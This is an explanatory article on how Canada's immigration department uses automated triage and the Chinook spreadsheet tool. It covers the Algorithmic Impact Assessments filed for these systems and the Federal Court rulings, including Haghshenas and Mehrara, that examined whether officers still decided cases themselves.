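IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven published AIAs and puts the visitor visa system at Level II. The system for spouses and partners inside Canada is also at Level II, and its AIA dates from August 2021. The department leaves the final decision to officers, which the Directive does not require at that level.

The Open Government Portal dates the visitor visa AIA to 21 January 2022, three days before the department announced the system's worldwide expansion. But the National Research Council had completed the peer review in 2018, before the Directive existed and at least three years before the expansion. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) states that the review does not cover everything in the Directive. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer,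 includes a review summary by Shared Services Canada, another federal body.

The Government of Canada's AIA for work permit applications made inside Canada shows how a team arrives at Level II. The system uses only rules that staff wrote and had a raw score of 52. The team answered "yes" when asked whether the stakes were very high and whether the system's assessments required judgement or discretion, and each answer added four points. But the team rated the effects on applicants' rights, dignity, health and income as "little to no impact", at one point each, because the tools can only approve. This reasoning makes sense for applicants whom the tools approve, but it overlooks those whose files reach an officer with a label showing that they were not routine.

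### What the officer sees

For each work permit application, officers see that label in a spreadsheet, next to key information from the file. The department presents the triage result in neutral terms and trains officers not to let it influence them. According to the user manual, the groups give "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level". Officers must also review the supporting documents.

These are sensible protections, but an officer who knows that the tool picks out the easiest cases can infer that a file it didn't pick is probably harder. Meurrens Law also suspects that knowing an application's tier could sway an officer. The department could test this by hiding the triage result from some officers until they have decided on eligibility.

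The department's existing quality check monitors whether officers make the same positive eligibility findings as the tools. Experienced officers, lawyers, policy specialists and data scientists also review the rules before the department introduces them and regularly afterwards. In its description of the check, the department doesn't give a disagreement rate or say whether the officers know the tool's decision. If they do, a high rate of agreement would prove little. Because the check concerns approvals, it would not reveal whether officers are harsher with files labelled complex.

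Outsiders cannot easily run their own test because the department keeps the rules and spreadsheets secret. It has a fair reason for the secrecy, since applicants who knew the rules could tailor their applications to get automatic approval.

### Chinook and the Directive

Most of the litigation is about a different tool, Chinook, which the department built on Microsoft Excel in 2018. It copies information from the department's case management system into a spreadsheet so that an officer can view many applications on one screen. It can also generate refusal notes from ready-made text. According to an affidavit that Meurrens Law quotes, officers who open the program see an instruction to write an individual note if the standard text does not reflect their reasons.

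The department has consistently denied that Chinook is an automated decision-maker. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing prepared for a parliamentary committee, says that the tool contains no artificial intelligence or decision-making algorithms and does not make or recommend decisions. The department's list of technologies adds that tools that do not make or recommend decisions do not need an AIA.

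Some critics say Chinook is AI. In 2023 slides, Jona Zyfi of the University of Toronto called an immigration department tool, apparently Chinook, "definitely AI" and a refusal mechanism for applicants from countries of the Global South. Meurrens Law's list of concerns is more useful than this argument, because the Directive covers simple programs as well as AI. The concerns include officers refusing applications in bulk without reading them carefully, and giving reasons made up of stock phrases.

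The department's argument was stronger before April 2023 because the Directive's wording was narrower then. The Secretariat's current examples of covered tasks include summarising client information for an officer who is deciding eligibility. Chinook selects and arranges that information and drafts reasons. It can also display "risk indicators", which officers enter to warn colleagues about trends, and keywords that mark urgent cases, such as a trip to a wedding. On the current wording, the better view is that the Directive covers systems like Chinook.

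Chinook may still be exempt because it predates April 2020, though the 2024 briefing does not make this argument. The briefing mentions a plan to move Chinook from Excel to the cloud, which might count as a significant modification and end any exemption.

After the parliamentary Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration made recommendations in its 8th and 12th reports, the department undertook an AIA for Chinook and a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines the tool's effects on different groups. The February 2024 briefing still gave "fall 2023" as the expected completion date for both. The department's undated list shows an AIA "in progress" for a spreadsheet tool that fits Chinook's description.

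In a December 2020 sample of overseas offices, the department measured an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 per cent from Chinook. A file that used to take an officer ten minutes would take about eight. The department attributes the gain partly to less waiting for slow systems and maintains that reviews are just as thorough. The figure alone does not distinguish time saved by waiting less from time saved by reading less.

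### Haghshenas and the officer's notes

The leading case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, wanted a work permit to start a lift and escalator business in Canada. After his application was refused in March 2022, he argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, had produced the decision. He said such a decision could not be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

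In the notes, however, the officer questioned a projected first-year profit of over $540,000 without any evidence of clients, and pointed out that the business plan included no warehouse costs. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, a description the department disputes, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that the use of AI was irrelevant to whether the decision was reasonable or fair, and dismissed the case.

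The result is easy to defend on these facts, because the notes are specific enough to suggest that someone read the plan. The judge's broader remark that a different approach would "elevate process over substance" is harder to reconcile with the rule against fettering, which is itself about process.

Other judges have taken a similar approach. Pushor Mitchell's *Are Decision-Makers Being Replaced with AI?* (2024) names *Khorasgani* (2023) and *Kumar* (2024) as similar rulings, and Meurrens Law reports that in *Luk* (2024) the court found that using algorithms or AI is not in itself unfair. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, and Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describe three more cases in which the argument about Chinook failed:

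| Case | Applicant's argument about Chinook | Evidence on who decided | Ruling on that argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raja* (2023) | It extracted information and generated notes too quickly for a fair assessment | Nothing showed that Chinook had caused the officer to miss a key point | Rejected |
| *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024) | A fast decision, with similar refusals for the whole family, meant the officer had left it to the software | The officer's reasons applied the law to the facts, and the relatives had used the same documents | Rejected as speculation |
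| *Pjetracaj* (2025) | The officer had delegated the decision, so the court should stop presuming that he had considered the evidence | No evidence that the officer had used Chinook | Rejected, because such a claim needs "clear evidence" |

Applicants have done better when the officer's reasons were poor. In *Safarian* (2023), Karas and Asadi report, the notes were mostly stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond did not object to stock phrases as such, but he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the same judge found that the officer had not properly considered a student's explanation of her study plan. The officer had used Chinook, and although Justice Grammond did not find that it had caused the error, he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

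Karas and Asadi published their review in July 2026. The latest ruling they discuss is from October 2024, and they call the court's approach "cautious and conventional".

### Mehrara and the deleted spreadsheets

The ruling that deals directly with fettering is the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business, applied to study management in Canada and bring her son. The officer doubted that her family ties would make her return home and did not see how the course fitted her career. According to the file, the officer had processed the application with "Chinook 3+".

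Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. She relied partly on an estimate of how little time the officer had for each file and on the similarity between the officer's affidavit and one from another case. Justice Battista called these concerns speculative. The officer had given sworn evidence and been cross-examined, and the judge accepted that Chinook organised information without assessing it.

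He set the refusal aside anyway, because the officer had not dealt with Mehrara's detailed study plan. He accepted the usual presumption that officers have considered all the evidence, but held that an applicant can rebut it by showing that the reasons do not analyze something important. An applicant therefore does not have to prove what the software did. The judge ordered a different officer to decide the case again and did not restrict the use of Chinook.

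This leaves a gap for applicants whose officer relied too heavily on the tool but gave reasons that looked adequate. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about refusal reasons that had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The matching timestamps could mean that nobody read the file, or that an officer read it carefully and then saved everything at once.

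A record of what the officer had on the screen would help to settle such questions, but every day the department deletes all the material that Chinook generates. It defends this on privacy grounds, since keeping the spreadsheets would create another database of personal information. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*, the issue had already come up in *Ocran* (2022), where the court left it for another case.

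The judge in Mehrara's case decided that the missing material was not relevant. The case management system held everything in the spreadsheet except the officer's temporary working notes, and her file had no risk indicators. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology.

But Justice Battista warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where a file has risk indicators. The deletion puts applicants in a difficult position if they need clear evidence of what Chinook did. The judge suggested that they first apply for an order to produce the records. If no records exist, the court can consider their absence when deciding whether the department has justified its decision. The department could avoid the dispute by saving a copy of each applicant's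 row in the case management system, which already holds nearly all the same information.

Whether the Directive covers Chinook matters here as well, because its record-keeping duties apply only to the systems it covers.

### Whether an applicant can enforce the Directive

None of these rulings is reported to have set aside a decision for breaching the Directive. The judges in *Haghshenas* and *Mehrara* do not mention the Directive, and neither Karas and Asadi nor Mondaq describes a case whose outcome depended on it. Such a ruling may still exist, because the Federal Court decides many more immigration cases than commentators write about.

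If the department had never published an AIA for the visitor visa system, a refused applicant could complain to the Secretariat. But because the Directive is an internal policy, she would still need an ordinary legal ground in court, such as reasons that ignored her evidence.

She might try to rely on the department's published promises. Canadian courts sometimes hold officials to clear commitments about procedure, and the department says in its work permit AIA that every application receives an "individualized assessment". That promise would probably add little, because the court already presumes that the officer considered everything and expects the applicant to show otherwise. A more specific promise, such as one that officers will not see the triage result, would be easier to enforce.

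Tao argues in *Fair Process* (2025) that judges struggle to review automated decisions because they do not understand the process behind them. He wants Parliament to add procedural protections to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. These would give applicants a law to rely on and officers a rule to point to if a manager wanted faster refusals. Tao is an immigration lawyer and was the applicants' expert in *Mehrara*, where the judge gave no weight to the parts of his affidavit that amounted to legal argument.

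### One decision and the whole system

A court file can contain the officer's notes, the applicant's documents and sometimes an affidavit or cross-examination. In *Mehrara*, this evidence established that the officer had seen no risk indicator and had not addressed the study plan, neither of which an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) could have shown.

These files come only from people who were refused and went to court. Applicants whose eligibility the triage tool approved seldom have a reason to sue, so judges rarely see the tool's approvals. A single refusal also cannot show whether the department sends applicants from some countries to the slow route more often than applicants from others, or whether officers on that route refuse them more readily.

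According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a parliamentary committee investigated in 2022 why study permit approval rates had fallen as low as 27 per cent among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. By 2023 the rate was 34 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for English-speaking African applicants. These figures do not show what part any computer system played. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the newer triage system produces uneven outcomes.

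Such a review would need approval rates for each triage group, broken down by country, and a sample of files that officers decided without seeing the triage result. For Chinook, it would also need to compare applicants who had a risk indicator with similar applicants who did not. The department does not keep overall statistics on indicators, so reviewers would have to collect them from the notes in individual files.
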